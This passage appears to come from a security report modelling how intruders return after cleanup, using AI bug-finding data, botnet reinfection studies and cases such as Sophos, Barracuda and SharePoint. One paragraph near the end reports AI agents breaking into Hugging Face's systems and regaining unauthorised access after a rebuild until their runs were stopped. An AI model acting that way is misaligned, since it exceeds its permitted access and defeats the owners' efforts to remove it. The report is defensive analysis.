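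Ablon and Bogart offer two possible reasons for the small overlap. Flaws may be so numerous that two searchers rarely find the same one, or so hard to find that few people find any. Both could be true. The two explanations led to the same advice in the years the data cover, but they have different implications for AI search. If flaws are few and hard to find, a tool that makes finding them easy will lead everyone to the same ones, and fixing those will leave attackers with few to exploit. If flaws are numerous, attackers and defenders can both search at full speed for years and rarely find the same ones.

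Suppose programmers add 100 new flaws a year to a body of software, and defenders find and fix 5% of its flaws each year. The number of flaws settles at 2,000, because defenders then fix 100 a year, as many as programmers add. An attacker who can find 1% of them a year discovers 20, and each lasts 20 years on average before defenders fix it.

If both sides search ten times as fast, the total settles at 200 flaws, and the attacker still finds 20 a year, now 10% of the total. But each flaw lasts only two years on average, so the attacker's stock of unfixed flaws shrinks from 400 to 40. The old stock would have lasted an intruder who uses up 30 exploits a year, one flaw each, about 22 years. The new stock would last little more than two years, after which the intruder could replace only 20 of the 30 exploits each year.

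If defenders find flaws but don't get them fixed, only the attacker speeds up, so the total stays at 2,000 and the attacker finds 200 a year. If both sides speed up, the backlog still takes years to clear, so the attacker finds about 160 flaws in the first year and about 35 a year by the fifth. The long-run result therefore favours owners much more than the first few years do.

### What the AI scans of 2026 found

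Mozilla is the clearest example of a software maker using AI to find flaws in its own product, the Firefox browser. It fixed 258 security bugs in all of 2025, and 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, according to monthly counts that the programmer Simon Willison copied from Mozilla's chart. Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs in a single evaluation. Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity, meaning that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them.

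Mozilla concludes that software like Firefox has a limited number of flaws and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. When only expert humans could find certain flaws, an attacker could spend months looking for one, and no defender could search everywhere with the same care. If machines can find everything that humans can, defenders can search everywhere that carefully. Mozilla hasn't seen any kind of flaw that humans can find and Mythos Preview can't, or any that an elite human researcher could not have found.

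Mozilla's engineers were more cautious two weeks later, writing that they had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs and that most scanning had covered particular files chosen by people and automated signals. Mozilla (2026) still listed new flaws in its advisory for Firefox 154, four major versions after the big April release. An OpenAI researcher reported one of them, and Mozilla's own staff found a group of others whose combined impact Mozilla rated high.

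Running the same scan with the same model and budget every few months, to see whether it finds fewer flaws each time, would test whether flaws are running out better than counting fixes. A team that searches ten times as hard will find more flaws whether 500 or 50,000 remain, so a large number of fixes doesn't show that few are left. Mozilla has not published results from repeated scans like these.

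Microsoft's monthly counts rose too. Bicer's (2026) digests for the patching company Action1 list 118 fixes for May (*Patch Tuesday May 2026*), 198 for June (*Patch Tuesday June 2026*) and 570 for July (*Patch Tuesday July 2026*). July's total was more than three times the 172 that Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday* (2025) counted for October 2025. The rise from the 55 in Bicer's *Patch Tuesday February 2026* is steeper, but that month was well below average. None of these counts shows how many of the flaws AI found.

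The largest public set of figures comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in widely used software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects and reports what it finds to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. A message on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserved the 22 May totals from Anthropic's dashboard, so they can be compared with the November totals from Anthropic (2026).

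| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. By then, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Most of the confirmed flaws had not yet reached maintainers through this review process.

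*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, gave three reasons for the low number of patches: the usual 90 days for producing a fix had not passed, some maintainers had patched flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason has since weakened, because by November all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, at least 60% of them would have remained unpatched.

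Some of those reports may not have needed patches. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside check, and warns that they may contain false positives. Around September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger on behalf of the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on its dashboard, but its ledger showed only 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos and confirmed one vulnerability.

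Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the data odd and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. These doubts weaken any claim about how many serious flaws exist, but they matter less for the finding that fixes lag behind, because setting aside a large share of the reports as false or trivial still leaves thousands of candidates that nobody has checked.

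### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Whether AI has shortened the shelf life of exploits depends on how often independent searchers now find the same flaw. In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, the analyst who made the React exploit, reported a flaw in an online shop that let anyone complete a purchase for free. According to The Decoder, he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. A staff member told him that once someone uses an AI tool to find a flaw, nearly identical reports follow within days.

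Ten strangers found the flaw within six weeks, so it stayed secret for a very short time by the standards of BUSBY's exploits. But it apparently still worked when Anand tried it, six weeks after the first report. The shop's owner could have fixed it after the first report but had not, so an attacker who had also found it could still have used it.

The researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. The rediscovery spoiled the flaw for any attacker who had been hoarding it and, for a while, made it available to all the others.

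Smaller examples point the same way. The founder of the security firm Intruder writes in TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'* that his company's automated system found a flaw in WordPress software that another researcher had found independently. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that had patches before Anthropic reported them. Those were 9% of the 202 flaws the ledger then listed as fixed, but Anthropic was still keeping the details of most other flaws secret, so outsiders can't calculate the share for all the flaws. Programmers may also have removed some of the 18 by rewriting the code, without anyone noticing the flaws.

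These cases make it likely that rediscovery is more common than in Ablon and Bogart's data, at least for flaws that current models find easily. They don't give a new yearly rate to replace 5.7%, because people write about the collisions they notice but not about the many cases where only one searcher found a flaw.

Attackers can search the same code with similar tools. Aspen Digital (2026) reports that AISI placed the downloadable model GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind the leading models, and that Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos Preview's findings with commercially available models and good supporting tools. In May, Google's threat intelligence group stopped an attacker from using a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. If defenders get the best models half a year early, the lead helps them a good deal where they fix flaws in weeks, but very little with the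 Glasswing reports that were still unpatched after five months.

### Where fixes arrive

Shared discovery helps owners most when the people who find a flaw can also fix it. Firefox is the best example, because Mozilla controls both the code and the updates. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Some of the flaws they removed were 15 or 20 years old, and any attacker who was saving one has lost it, along with every exploit chain that depended on it. Anthropic reports that businesses fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks of the launch of Claude Security, a scanning tool it sells. That is about 100 a day, compared with about three a day for the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects.

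A design change can make a whole class of flaws useless to attackers, however quickly they find them. Outside researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's restricted process by altering shared templates that the privileged part of the browser relied on. Mozilla froze the templates instead of fixing each case. In the logs of their AI scans, its engineers found many attempts to use this route, which the new design had stopped.

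Other software gets fixes differently. A volunteer who maintains a small library has to read each report, check it, write a patch and release it. Developers whose products include the library then have to adopt the new version, and the products' owners have to install it. Anthropic's count of patched flaws covers only the maintainers' releases, and the company notes that the patches may not have been widely installed. An intruder could search for flaws in these libraries, knowing that even if someone else reports a flaw, the report may sit unread for months.

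Fixing flaws also gives attackers new exploits for a while, because each published patch shows them where the flaw was. Suppose that one in 100 of the 570 flaws Microsoft fixed in July would let a stranger into a machine, and that an AI could turn those into exploits. That makes about six in a month, or 68 a year at the same rate, more than twice the budget of 30. These exploits work only until owners install the update, so a burst of AI-assisted fixing replaces long-lived secret flaws with a larger number of short-lived public ones. This helps owners who update within a day or two but leaves those who take six weeks worse off until the backlog clears.

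Programmers also keep adding flaws. Axelrod and Iliev described the pool of undiscovered zero-days as "ever renewable", because each new version that fixes old flaws also adds new code. Mozilla worries in a footnote that AI-written code may become too complicated for people to understand, and that its bugs may multiply at least as fast as the ability to find them. In the small model above, defenders who search and fix ten times as fast cut the total from 2,000 flaws to 200. If programmers using AI then add 1,000 flaws a year instead of 100, the total returns to 2,000, and an attacker searching ten times as fast as before finds 200 of them a year.

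## Botnets and phone spyware that rely on reinfection

Some attackers already rely on reinfecting devices. A botnet is a group of hijacked devices that one operator controls over the internet, often to flood websites with traffic or to disguise where an attack comes from. Several botnets of home routers and cameras have used malware that disappears when the device restarts, so their operators kept them going by breaking into the same devices again or into similar ones. At least one iPhone spyware campaign also relied on reinfection, with far fewer targets and far more valuable exploits.

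### Raptor Train

The best-measured case is Raptor Train, a botnet of home and small-office routers, internet cameras, video recorders and storage drives. *Derailing the Raptor Train* (2024), by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecoms company Lumen, traces the botnet to May 2020 and attributes it to Flax Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state. It peaked in June 2023 at more than 60,000 devices.

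Its main malware ran only in memory and deleted its own file from disk, so it was hard to find, but a restart removed it. The operators usually built nothing to survive a restart. In a 2023 campaign against certain models, a script on the device contacted the operators' servers every hour for instructions, but that script ran in memory too.

In a sample of about 30,000 devices, the average one stayed in the botnet for a little over 17 days. By August 2024 the botnet nevertheless held about 30,000 devices at a time. To stay that size, it had to gain devices as fast as it lost them:

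new devices per day = devices held ÷ average stay = 30,000 ÷ 17 ≈ 1,800

That is more than 50,000 a month. Black Lotus Labs also reported that one of the operators' servers delivered more than 20,000 pieces of malware in a sample period from December 2023 to January 2024. If the sample covered both months in full, that is about 320 a day, enough to sustain some 5,500 devices. This is roughly consistent with the botnet's size early in 2024, when it had fewer than 10,000 devices.

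The true replacement rate may be lower than 1,800, because researchers who watch a botnet from the network see only IP addresses. Internet providers often give home customers new addresses, so a router whose address changes can look like one device lost and another gained.

Black Lotus Labs thinks the operators did without persistence because vulnerable devices were so plentiful. They were probably exploiting more than 20 types of device, using both zero-days and n-days. The botnet also grew whenever the operators added control servers. They had at most five until 2022 and about 60 by the summer of 2024. This suggests that the operators' capacity limited the botnet's size more than a shortage of devices, though they may also have added servers because they had more devices to manage.

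A steady total gives little information about any particular device. If the operators pick at random from a pool of vulnerable devices, the time before they retake a lost device depends on the size of the pool. The table assumes 30,000 devices held for 17 days each.

| Vulnerable devices within reach | Share held at any moment | Average wait before a lost device is retaken |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 50% | 17 days |
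| 100,000 | 30% | 40 days |
| 300,000 | 10% | 5 months |
| 1 million | 3% | 18 months |

Nobody has published the size of the pool of devices or the share of new infections that were reinfections. Raptor Train could have maintained its size for years while almost never reinfecting a router it had lost.

The servers the operators worked from lasted about 75 days on average, and most were rented. Devices stayed in the botnet for an average of only 17 days, so without the servers, half would have been gone after 12 days and all but about 900 after two months.

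In September 2024 the FBI took control of those servers and used them to send commands that disabled the malware, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*. Someone tried to stop the operation by flooding the FBI's servers with traffic, but failed. The Department of Justice says that Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing, built the botnet and let customers log in to control the devices. Disabling the malware did not repair the flaws, so anyone with an exploit and new servers could still infect the same devices.

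### Mirai and the devices that stayed clean

Raptor Train's malware descended from Mirai, which spread through cameras, video recorders and routers in 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) covers seven months of its activity. Each infected device scanned the internet for other devices and tried to log in with factory-set passwords from a list of 62. Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000.

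Mirai deleted its own file after installation to hide itself, so its infections did not survive a restart. Many people inferred that restarted devices would be reinfected, and the botnet's steady size is consistent with that. But Antonakakis and colleagues counted infected devices each hour and did not measure how often the same device was reinfected.

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* measured reinfection among 220 customers of an internet provider who had Mirai on a device at home. When the provider cut infected customers off from most of the internet and told them why, 92% were clean within 14 days. Only 5% of the customers who got rid of the infection were reinfected in the next five months. This surprised the researchers, because the malware did return in their laboratory tests.

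At that pace, a cleaned household would wait about eight years on average for its next infection. Some owners had probably changed the password or unplugged the device, and between 58% and 74% of comparable customers got clean without being notified. Mirai also infected whatever devices it happened to find, whereas an operator with a list of lost devices could try each one again. Still, this is the best available measurement of what happens to individual devices, and it suggests that few are reinfected.

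An intruder that loses a device at every restart also has to compete with other intruders to get it back. Mirai closed the login services it had used to get in and shut down rival malware, including other versions of Mirai. A restart removed those defences along with the infection, so another operator could infect the device first. After Mirai's author published its code, Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 separate groups of control servers.

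Mirai infections peaked at 600,000 in late November 2016, when a new version began exploiting a flaw in routers. Deutsche Telekom soon patched its customers' routers through an automatic update system, and the spike subsided. By the end of February 2017, infections had fallen to about 100,000. They fell furthest at a few internet providers, such as Telefónica Colombia (98.5%), which suggests that those companies had acted.

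The botnets continued to shrink that year, according to The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017). The security firm SecurityScorecard identified 184,258 infected addresses in the year to July 2017 and 34,062 in the following quarter. A quarter of the yearly figure is about 46,000, so the decline may be smaller than it looks. Ken Munro of the consultancy Pen Test Partners thought the botnets were small mainly because the malware did not survive a restart. If he was right, reinfection was not making up for the devices lost to restarts, even though these were some of the worst-protected devices on the internet.

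### The KV-botnet after the FBI's cleanup

Another Chinese state-backed group, Volt Typhoon, used a smaller network called the KV-botnet to hide the origin of its attacks on American infrastructure. Most of the devices were Cisco and Netgear routers so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. The botnet's malware also ran only in memory.

In December 2023 the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of American routers and blocked them from contacting the control servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* warns that the protection was temporary. Restarting a router undid the FBI's changes and left it vulnerable again, and the routers would never receive a patch.

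The operators reacted within days of the FBI's first warrant on 6 December. Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet* describes a burst of attacks from their exploit server that lasted eight hours on 8 December, about ten hours the next day and one hour on 11 December. The server contacted 3,045 devices, although the botnet had averaged a little over 100 a month. Of the devices contacted, 2,158 were a single type of Netgear firewall, about a third of all such firewalls on the internet.

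It is less clear how many devices the operators regained. Black Lotus Labs found that 630 of the 3,045 had contact with the operators' server on more than one day in December, and calls this a "net reinfection rate" of 20.69%. But contact on two days could mean that the operators lost a device and retook it, or failed the first time and tried again. The counts are also rough, since the timeline lists 3,246 addresses targeted on 9 December alone, more than the total for all the days.

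Part of the surge may have been unrelated to the cleanup. The operators had attacked about 170 of the same firewalls on 5 December and started using a backup server that day, before the FBI had its warrant. At the time, Black Lotus Labs suspected the operators were preparing for more activity over the holidays.

The operators stopped because they lost their servers; the routers were as easy to break into as before. On 12 and 13 December Lumen began discarding all traffic between its network and the known control servers. The operators moved to backup servers, which Lumen blocked on 8 January. Black Lotus Labs saw no new control servers that month and concluded that this part of the botnet was no longer working. It can see only the traffic that Lumen sees, but MITRE ATT&CK's entry, *KV Botnet Activity*, also gives January 2024 as the last sighting.

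ITPro's *The infamous Volt Typhoon hacker group is back* reports that in November 2024 SecurityScorecard saw the group exploiting the same old Cisco and Netgear models through new infrastructure. This is consistent with the original network having ended, since the operators could abandon their servers and keep using the same exploits.

A sister network called JDY, which the group used to scan the internet for targets, has the longest record. It went silent for about 15 days after the takedown, apparently because the operators were busy trying to save the rest, and shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 by mid-January 2024. Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*, from June 2026, puts it above 1,500 again. Security Affairs' *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks* reports that the largest share of the addresses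 JDY scanned belonged to networks of the US military and associated bodies.

Botnets that criminals run for profit can return faster. In August 2024, AISURU attacked the platforms that distribute a Chinese video game. APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025) reports that the botnet stopped in September, after researchers exposed it, and came back with a new version in October and another in late November.

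### Operation Triangulation

In June 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported finding spyware on its employees' iPhones. It named the campaign Operation Triangulation and traced the earliest infections to 2019. The attack began with an iMessage whose attachment ran without any action by the owner, and the full chain used four zero-days.

This spyware also ran only in memory. After a restart, the attackers had to send another message and repeat the whole chain, and Kaspersky found signs on several phones that they had done so. If the phone stayed on, the spyware removed itself after 30 days unless the attackers extended that period.

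Raptor Train's operators had so many devices to choose from that they didn't need to keep any particular one infected. The attackers behind Triangulation wanted particular people's phones, and Kaspersky thought the spyware lacked persistence because of restrictions in the iPhone's operating system. An iPhone checks its system software as it starts, so surviving a restart would probably have required another exploit. The attackers avoided needing that exploit by sending the chain again, but each time they risked exposing the four exploits they already had.

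Suppose such an attacker follows 50 phones that each restart once a week, and each delivery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading someone to discover the exploit chain. Reinfecting the phones after every restart takes 2,600 deliveries a year, and the chance that the chain stays undiscovered for the year is about 7%. If the phones restart once a month, the chance is 55%. With spyware that survives restarts, the attacker needs only 50 deliveries, and the chance is 95%.

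Before installing the spyware, the attackers' software examined each phone, apparently to avoid handing the exploits to a researcher. This worked for years, until Kaspersky noticed odd traffic from phones on its office Wi-Fi. Spyware that survived restarts might have been detected the same way. But because the attackers kept sending the exploit chain, Kaspersky's researchers could intercept later attacks and recover the exploits. Apple issued fixes in June and July 2023, which blocked the chain on every phone whose owner installed them.

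### Why a chosen system is different

For the botnets, reinfection did replace persistence. Their operators wanted a large number of devices and did not care which ones. Black Lotus Labs notes that owners are unlikely to notice an infected router, because it keeps working and they have no tools for inspecting it. An owner who restarts the router because the internet is slow unknowingly removes the malware, but the router comes back online with the same flaw, so the operators can reinfect it about as easily as before.

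In most of these cases, the operators got back in through the same flaws, which owners had not patched or, on the oldest routers, could not patch. The botnets are therefore weak evidence about an intruder who has to find a new way in after a competent cleanup. Triangulation is closer to that case, since nobody could have patched its zero-days at the time, but its victims did not know that restarting their phones had removed the spyware.

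Writing exploits faster would probably add little to a botnet of neglected routers, because the operators already had more vulnerable devices than they used. It would matter more for a botnet of better-maintained devices, which might stay the same size even if every owner patched, as long as new flaws kept appearing in one product or another.

Infecting another system doesn't help an intruder who has lost access to the particular one they need. An owner who knows about the intrusion can replace the device, as the FBI urged owners of the old routers to do, or close the way in, as Deutsche Telekom did for its own customers' routers. A large AI model also could not run on a botnet of routers and cameras, because they have very little computing power.

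Volt Typhoon accepted losing its routers whenever they restarted, but American agencies reported in February 2024 that it had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The networks it reached through the routers included communications, energy, transport and water systems, where the FBI's director said it was preparing to cause harm in a future conflict. To do that, it would need access when the conflict came.

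## Organisations that threw intruders out and were entered again

An organisation that has investigated a break-in, unlike most owners of infected home routers, knows about the intruder and can watch for the next attempt. Public accounts of four such cases show who came back, how soon and by what route. In two of them, the intruders were still inside after the victims had tried to remove them.

### The State Department's email, 2014–15

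In October 2014 hackers got into the US State Department's unclassified email system. US officials believed they were Russian. The Register's *Hellooo, NSA?* (2015) reports that the break-in began when somebody with an unpatched browser clicked a link to a malicious website. The department shut down its worldwide email one Friday in November and spent the weekend trying to improve security and block the intruders. According to a CNN report carried by GantNews, technicians were still trying to get them out the following March.

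In Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017), Richard Ledgett, then deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), described a fight of about 24 hours inside a government network. He said that when the defenders cut the channel the attackers used to send commands to their malware, the attackers opened another. Ledgett named neither the victim nor the country, and he put the fight in late 2015. Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017) reports that the NSA confirmed he had the date wrong, and that the Washington Post linked the fight to the State Department breach.

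Ledgett said the defenders eventually expelled the intruders, but this probably took months. According to a February 2015 Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Three Months Later, State Department Hasn’t Rooted Out Hackers* (Dissent, 2015), officials, contractors and the NSA had repeatedly scanned the network and taken some systems offline, but still saw signs of the hackers. Each time investigators blocked one of the hackers' tools, the hackers altered it slightly and tried again. By then they had also spread to the department's computers overseas. Staff could not shut down the whole network to freeze the infection because the department needed it running.

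On 13 March 2015 the department took parts of the network offline again. Officials called this a final attempt to get rid of the malware, according to East Idaho News' *State Dept. Shuts Down Email After Cyber Attack* (2015). *State Dept unclassified computer network back online* (Lee, 2015) reports that service was back to normal by 17 March. The eviction most likely happened during this outage, though Ledgett gave no date.

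For about four months, the hackers kept losing tools without losing access. An attacker can open a new command channel only if it still has a foothold in the network, so Ledgett's fight is an example of persistence under pressure, not re-entry. Losing a tool did little to hinder the hackers, because a small change was often enough to make it useful again. Hackett (2015), in *U.S. officials say Russians hacked White House computer system*, reports that the hackers apparently also used the State Department to get into a White House network.

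The intruders may have returned years later. In March 2021 reporters learned that suspected Russian hackers had stolen thousands of the department's emails. According to HSToday, the theft affected two bureaus, which deal with Europe and East Asia. Free Russia Forum's *Russia suspected of stealing thousands of State Department emails* (2021) says it was unclear whether the theft was part of the SolarWinds campaign, in which Russian hackers entered many networks through one supplier's software. If it was, and the same group was responsible, the intruders re-entered with a new exploit up to six years after the eviction, by a route that no cleanup in 2015 could have closed. It may instead have been a different Russian group.

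### Sophos's firewalls, 2018–2023

Sophos is a British security company that sells firewalls, mostly to mid-sized organisations. Its *Hunter versus spy* (2024) summarises five years of attacks on those firewalls by several groups based in China. The first sign came in December 2018 at Cyberoam, Sophos's Indian subsidiary, where a computer that ran an overhead display began scanning the company's network. Sophos found a hidden implant on the computer.

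The first mass attack on Sophos customers came in April 2020. The attackers used a zero-day against about 81,000 firewalls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Hacker Charged for Conspiring to Develop and Deploy Malware*. Sophos cleaned its customers' firewalls in about two days. Its *Pacific Rim timeline* describes an automatic fix that patched the flaw, removed the malware Sophos had identified, and made the firewalls send back more data about their activity. The attackers had tried to block such fixes by repeatedly switching off the setting that let firewalls accept them. After the cleanup, they modified their malware.

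The earlier exploit budget assumed 200 re-entries before an exploit stopped working. This exploit reached about 400 times that many devices. But Sophos could then fix the flaw remotely on every firewall that still accepted fixes, so the attackers had far fewer unpatched devices to return to than if each customer had to install the fix.

The attacks continued through other flaws. Sophos' *Pacific Rim Timeline 2018-2024* lists a new one in mid-2020, another in Cyberoam's devices late that year, and two more in March and September 2022, each following the previous one by roughly two, five, 16 and six months respectively. In 2023 attackers got around the patch for the last of these flaws, but only on firewalls with older software. Until then, each wave relied on a flaw that customers could not have fixed during the previous cleanup. The Sophos account is therefore the best public record of repeated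 attacks using new exploits.

Sophos's record covers attacks on a product and does not give the number of customers that attackers entered twice. One Tibetan exile organisation may have been entered twice. Sophos and another security firm, Volexity, helped a Tibetan exile organisation after an attack that used tools Sophos had seen ten days earlier on an exploit developer's device. Attackers also used the March 2022 flaw against a Tibetan exile organisation before anyone reported the flaw to Sophos. If the two were the same organisation, the attackers had returned to a chosen target through a flaw it could not have patched.

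The additional data led Sophos to the attackers' own equipment. Uren (2024) explains in *Sophos' Five-Year-Long Cyber Knife Fight With Chinese APTs* that the company identified a firewall on which the attackers had tested their exploits in February 2020, two months before the mass attack, and found related devices through trial registrations. Sophos then secretly installed monitoring software on devices it was highly confident belonged to exploit developers, and used what it learned to fix flaws before attackers could use them widely. It released one fix alongside several unrelated minor ones so that attackers studying its updates would not realise what it knew.

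Sophos also used this access to obtain a bootkit, malware that loads before the operating system and can therefore survive extensive cleaning. The attackers were building the most durable kind of implant even though they kept finding new flaws in the same product. Sophos has never seen anyone deploy the bootkit.

Ross McKerchar, Sophos's head of security, told Uren's colleague Patrick Gray that the effort had greatly reduced harm to customers. He said early waves had affected tens of thousands of customers, while Sophos could limit or prevent later waves. He has an interest in presenting the effort as a success, and the attackers also chose fewer targets. SecurityWeek reports that from late 2021 they concentrated on government, healthcare and critical infrastructure in the Asia-Pacific region. They also hid better and tried to stop firewalls from sending data to Sophos. McKerchar writes in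 *From the frontlines* that the organisations he believes were responsible remained very active.

### Barracuda's email gateways, 2023

Barracuda's Email Security Gateway is a device that filters an organisation's email. A group that Mandiant calls UNC4841 had exploited a zero-day in it for months before Barracuda noticed malicious activity on 18 May 2023. Mandiant believes the group was spying for the Chinese government. SecurityWeek reported that about 5% of the devices were compromised, and Mandiant found that almost a third of the affected organisations were government agencies.

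CRN's *China Behind ‘Wide-Ranging’ Barracuda Attacks, Mandiant Says* reports that Barracuda sent a patch to every device on 20 May, a day after it discovered the flaw, and a second patch the next day. TechTarget's *Chinese nation state actor behind Barracuda ESG attacks* reports that the attackers changed their methods on the day of the second patch. On 30 May they began installing a new backdoor, which lets an intruder back into a machine, at selected victims. Barracuda offered free replacements for all affected devices from 31 May, and on 6 June it repeated its advice to isolate and replace them immediately. In early June the attackers made another push to keep access to particular victims, the most intense activity Mandiant recorded in the campaign.

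The patch fixed the flaw. Tech Newsday's *Barracuda email gateways in US, Canadian government departments hit* reports that Mandiant and Barracuda found no evidence that anyone successfully exploited it after 20 May. The attackers kept their access through malware they had already installed. TechTarget adds that they had prepared the later backdoors in case somebody discovered the campaign. Barracuda therefore had not evicted them on 20 May, and their continued access was persistence rather than re-exploitation.

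The attackers put several backdoors on the same device for redundancy, according to Mandiant's Austin Larsen in Dark Reading's *Critical Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Linked to Novel Chinese APT*. In late August the FBI was still telling users to isolate and replace the devices. A small number of high-value victims were still at risk then, according to Cybersecurity Dive, because the attackers had designed the malware to outlast attempts to remove it.

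Replacing a device removes every implant on it, but leaves any that the intruder has put elsewhere in the network. Replacing it with the same product also does little against an attacker who can find new flaws quickly. UNC4841 apparently had no second exploit ready in May 2023. An attacker who could produce one in a day might have waited for the owners to replace their devices and then broken into the new ones.

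### SharePoint, 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents, which many organisations run on their own servers. On 8 July 2025 Microsoft patched two flaws that attackers could combine in an attack called ToolShell. According to the security firm Trellix, another firm, CODE WHITE, reproduced the attack on 14 July, and on 18 July the Dutch company Eye Security found attackers using a related one on a large scale. The attackers had found variants of the flaws that the patches did not fix.

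Rapid7's *ToolShell exploitation threat report* counts more than 400 compromised servers between 17 and 21 July, when more than 8,000 servers were reachable from the internet. Microsoft issued emergency patches for SharePoint 2019 on 20 July and SharePoint 2016 on 22 July, according to Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

An owner who installed the first patches on the day they came out was exposed again within about ten days. By the definitions used here, a break-in through the variants counts as a fresh exploit, because the owner could not have blocked it on 8 July. The first patch may have made such a break-in easier by showing attackers which part of the program to examine. People took days to get from the patch to mass attacks on the variants. The tests described earlier suggest that an AI might do this in hours, although they mostly measured how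 fast it could exploit a flaw that a patch had fixed, not one that a patch had missed.

Computer Weekly's *Patch ToolShell SharePoint zero day immediately says Microsoft* explains that attackers who had entered a server also stole the cryptographic keys that determine whom the server trusts. This gave them a second way back in, because installing a patch does not replace the keys. An attacker could use keys kept from the first intrusion to re-enter a fully patched server. Rapid7 concluded that the attackers had designed the campaign to outlast patching.

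The remedy is simple if the owner knows about it. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer group, scanned the internet for compromised servers and warned their owners. It told them to change all keys and credentials, look for other ways the intruders could get in and consider restoring the server from a clean backup (DIVD, 2025). The counts of compromised servers don't show how many owners skipped these steps, or how many intruders used stolen keys to return.

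| Case | Eviction | Return | Route | What defenders changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Probably 13–17 March 2015 | Possibly a theft reported in March 2021 | Unknown; fresh exploit if part of SolarWinds | Two shutdowns, repeated scans, no remote access to email | Intruders expelled after months |
| Sophos | Late April 2020 | About two months later, against the same product | Fresh exploits | Automatic fixes, more data from firewalls, monitoring of attackers' devices | Attackers still active, with fewer victims per wave |
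| Barracuda | Replacement of devices from 31 May 2023 | None through the patched flaw | Implants that survived the patch | Two fixes, then replacement | A few victims still at risk in August |
| SharePoint | Patches of 8 July 2025, then 20 and 22 July | Within about ten days of the first patch | Fresh exploit, or stolen keys | New patches, new keys | Depended on whether each owner changed the keys |

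AI agents have also come back after a cleanup. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and agents regained unauthorised access within about a day of a rebuild. They apparently used a kind of weakness that the cleanup had not closed, so this was closer to re-entry through something left behind than through a new exploit. The activity ended when OpenAI stopped the runs, which took away the agents' operating base.

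### How often intruders come back

Security firms that respond to break-ins could in principle count how many evicted intruders return, but none appears to publish such a figure. The closest is in Kutscher's summary of Mandiant's cases, which lists "prior compromise" as the way in for 10% of intrusions in 2025. For ransomware the share was 30%, twice that of the year before. "Prior compromise" means that one group broke in and passed its access to another, not that an evicted intruder returned.

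The median time between one group's break-in and its hand-off of access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. An owner who removes the ransomware and the tools used to deploy it may leave the first group's access in place, and that group could pass it to somebody else.

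A direct count of repeat cases would also be hard to interpret. Suppose 50 of the 500 intrusions a firm handles in a year are returns by an intruder the victim had already evicted. If the organisations that might have called the firm carried out 500 evictions the year before, 10% of those evictions failed to last. If they carried out 5,000, only 1% did. The firm would not know which, because it doesn't hear about victims who cleaned up by themselves or hired a competitor.

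It also doesn't hear from victims who haven't noticed that the intruder is back, so its count would leave out the stealthiest returns. The count would also be biased in the other direction, because large companies and government agencies are more likely both to hire investigators and to interest an intruder enough that it tries again. The study of Mirai, which found that only 5% of cleaned households were reinfected, avoided these problems by following a whole group of customers after the cleanup. A similar study of organisations would need to record each eviction, follow every organisation for a year or two, and identify the attacker and the route whenever someone got in.

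So far there are only practitioners' impressions. In Frontline's interview *Ellen Nakashima* (2017), the Washington Post reporter, who covered Russian hacking, says that before the State Department fight, Russian hackers usually left when defenders evicted them, went quiet for perhaps a year, and then came back.

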